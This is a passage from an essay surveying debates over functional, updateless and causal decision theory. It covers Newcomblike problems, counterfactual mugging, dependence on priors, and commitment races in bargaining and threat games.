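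*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by appealing to the link between the agent's procedure and the prediction. Demski argues that the agent's choice should be judged by the probabilities that define the problem, under which people who take Left almost never see a bomb. He compares the agent to a gambler who complains after losing a bet that had a trillion trillion to one odds in his favor. The comparison overlooks that the gambler can no longer change his bet, whereas the agent can still take Right and live.

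A defender can answer that someone who would take Right at this point is the kind of person who pays $100 in almost every case. Paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, because once the man is in town, he knows he would be better off keeping his money. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore has to let the hitchhiker break his promise.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, notes in another comment on the essay that it is unclear what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, it takes Left, so a real person who sees a bomb knows the predictor has made a mistake, and even an updateless agent takes Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes this ambiguity by making both boxes transparent and having the predictor ask what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

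If the simulation does see a bomb, Dai thinks a selfish agent has good reason to take Right. Left kills her if she is real, and if she is the simulation, she stops existing as soon as she chooses, so the choice makes no difference to her. UDT can't give this answer because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

A reader objects that even a selfish person would have committed to Left before looking. Dai grants this, but says that someone who hadn't committed could still call taking Right rational, and Dai isn't sure how to answer that person. AI systems may be buildable without such selfish values, but humans seem to have them, so updateless choice may be reflectively consistent only for agents with different values from ours.

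### Whether the better theory makes people richer

Supporters of FDT often argue that its followers end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on who is being compared. CDT's followers do better among people already facing blackmail, but FDT's followers may do better among people in general because they face blackmail less often. He prefers to compare theories across a wide range of problems without asking how the agents got into them, though he admits that he can't prove this test is the right one.

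MacAskill makes the charge of circularity explicit. CDT, EDT and FDT each recommend the act with the highest expected utility, but they calculate it differently, so judging a theory the winner by its own method assumes what is in dispute. MacAskill would apply CDT separately to acts and to dispositions, so Rachel could wish to be like Irene and still take the $1,000.

Demski's standard is expected utility calculated from the prior, the probabilities the agent had before she learned anything about her situation. MacAskill objects that this would require someone to order an avocado sandwich if she used to expect to prefer avocado, even after she has found that she prefers hummus. Demski answers that the prior is used to rank policies, and the best policy is to order whichever one she turns out to like. This answer avoids the absurd result, but a causal theorist still has no reason to accept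 the standard.

Demski also argues that the theories aren't on an equal footing, because CDT agents would often choose FDT for later problems, while FDT agents would keep FDT. But as the case of Son-of-CDT shows, CDT agents would choose FDT only for problems where the prediction depends on the agent after the switch.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, states a measure that doesn't belong to any one theory. A policymaker who can give a whole population the same decision theory, perhaps through education, wants the one that produces the highest average utility. Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, under which each agent maximizes her own counterfactual utility, meaning the utility she would get from each act. In Sjölander's formulation, CDT instead uses an act's average effect in the population.

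Suppose 60 percent of people would be better off smoking and the other 40 percent not smoking, and each person gets 1 from the better choice and 0 from the worse. If everyone followed CDT in this sense, everyone would smoke, and the average result would be 0.6. If everyone followed personal decision theory, each person would make the choice that was better for her, and the average would be 1.

Sjölander proves that personal decision theory is optimal on this measure under two assumptions:

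- The beliefs that each theory uses are correct.
- An agent's decision theory affects her utility only through her acts.

The result depends mostly on the first assumption. For personal decision theory, it means that each agent knows exactly what she would get from each act, so it is unsurprising that she can't do better.

The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Personal decision theory and CDT both recommend two boxes there, while EDT recommends one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction would rise if people followed CDT instead of EDT. CDT then does better on this measure only if

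$$\Delta<\frac{x}{z},$$

where $x$ is the small sum and $z$ the large one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, $\Delta$ would have to be below 0.001.

So a policymaker who expected accurate predictors should teach people to take one box, whether through EDT or FDT. A causal theorist can agree, because the teaching comes before the prediction and helps to cause it. Sjölander's measure clarifies what "performs better" means, but it evaluates what to teach people, and causal theorists never claimed that two-boxing was the best thing to teach.

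### Dependence on the prior

An updateless agent's earlier and later selves agree because both use the prior. Her choices therefore depend on it permanently. In counterfactual mugging, being willing to pay $100 after heads is what earns the agent $10,000 after tails. Suppose the coin may be biased, and let $h$ be her prior probability for heads. A policy of paying is worth

$$10{,}000(1-h)-100h$$

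dollars more than a policy of refusing, so she pays if $h$ is below about 0.990.

If two updateless agents have priors for heads of 0.98 and 0.995, and both see the coin land heads, the first pays and the second refuses. In ordinary learning, differences between priors tend to matter less as evidence accumulates. Here the difference remains because both agents keep giving weight to the history in which the coin landed tails.

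Demski points out that UDT is fully defined when a single player has a complete tree of the possible chances and choices, with a probability on each branch. But most real decisions lack such a tree. A blackmail victim, for instance, would need to know what probability, before receiving any threat, she should have given to someone blackmailing her by mistake.

It is even less clear what an updateless agent should do about mathematics. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with a distant digit of π and asks for $100 if the digit is even. An updateless agent who has calculated the digit would have to act as if she hadn't. But she needs some mathematics to evaluate her policies, and nothing determines which results she should ignore. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists this "logical updatelessness" as an open problem.

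### Races to commit

Two logical agents can also have problems when each tries to set its policy first. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If he refuses, neither gets anything. A CDT responder accepts $1, since that is better than nothing. Arbital says that a logical agent playing a CDT agent can get $9 in either role if each knows the other's code, because the CDT agent adapts to whatever policy it sees.

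Two logical agents can't both get $9. If the proposer insists on offering $1 and the responder insists on refusing anything below $9, both get nothing. Each wants the other to treat its policy as fixed and adapt to it. An updateless agent already acts on the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its opponent, so it can't gain an advantage over another updateless agent by committing earlier.

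Arbital suggests a compromise. A responder who thinks that $5 is fair accepts a lower offer of $q$ dollars with probability

$$\left(\frac{5}{10-q}\right)^{1.01}.$$

The responder then accepts an offer of $4 about 83 percent of the time. The proposer expects about $4.99, slightly less than the $5 he would get by making a fair offer. Small disagreements about what is fair therefore cost little, but large ones cost a lot. If both players follow this approach and each thinks she deserves $9, they reach a deal only about 11 percent of the time. According to Arbital, nobody has derived the fair share from first principles.

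Threats raise the same problem. Suppose that either player in a prisoner's dilemma can also launch a nuclear weapon, which costs each of them 100. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each, and a lone defector gets 3. One player threatens to launch unless he can defect while the other cooperates. Arbital suggests that the victim might give in 98.8 percent of the time and launch her own weapon otherwise. The blackmailer then expects

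$$0.988\times3-0.012\times100\approx1.76,$$

which is less than the 2 he would get by cooperating. But the victim expects to lose 1.2 whenever someone is reckless enough to threaten her anyway.

An agent who might have to carry out such a policy could prefer not to know the other player's code. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's statement that FDT agents never assign a negative value to information. Arbital expresses hope for an equilibrium in which everyone ignores blackmail, but says that nobody has yet derived one from plausible assumptions.

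### Wei Dai's doubts

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai is no longer sure that UDT is even on the right track. Dai thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, may have been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and that philosophers might have taken more interest if the institute had said that this line of work had uncovered new problems.

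In one of these problems, most agents in a population follow timeless or updateless decision theory, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which. They meet in random pairs to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Suppose 10 percent follow CDT. If the logical agents cooperate, each expects $0.9\times2=1.8$, more than the 1 each would get if everyone defected. But a CDT agent expects $0.9\times3+0.1\times1=2.8$ by defecting.

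The payoffs depend only on what the players do, so this looks like a fair problem in which CDT does better. A defender of logical decision theory could reply that if a logical agent defected, the other logical agents would have defected too, so she could never have had the CDT agent's 2.8. That explains why she doesn't want to switch, but it weakens the argument that the right theory is the one whose followers end up richest.

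Dai also has doubts about how UDT handles anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to infer from one's own existence or place in the world. UDT treats rival approaches to such reasoning as different preferences, and Dai asks whether that is right and where those preferences would come from. UDT also assumes an agent can read its own source code and work out which other agents' decisions are logically tied to its own. People can't do this, and Dai knows of no definitive account of how they should reason about such ties instead.
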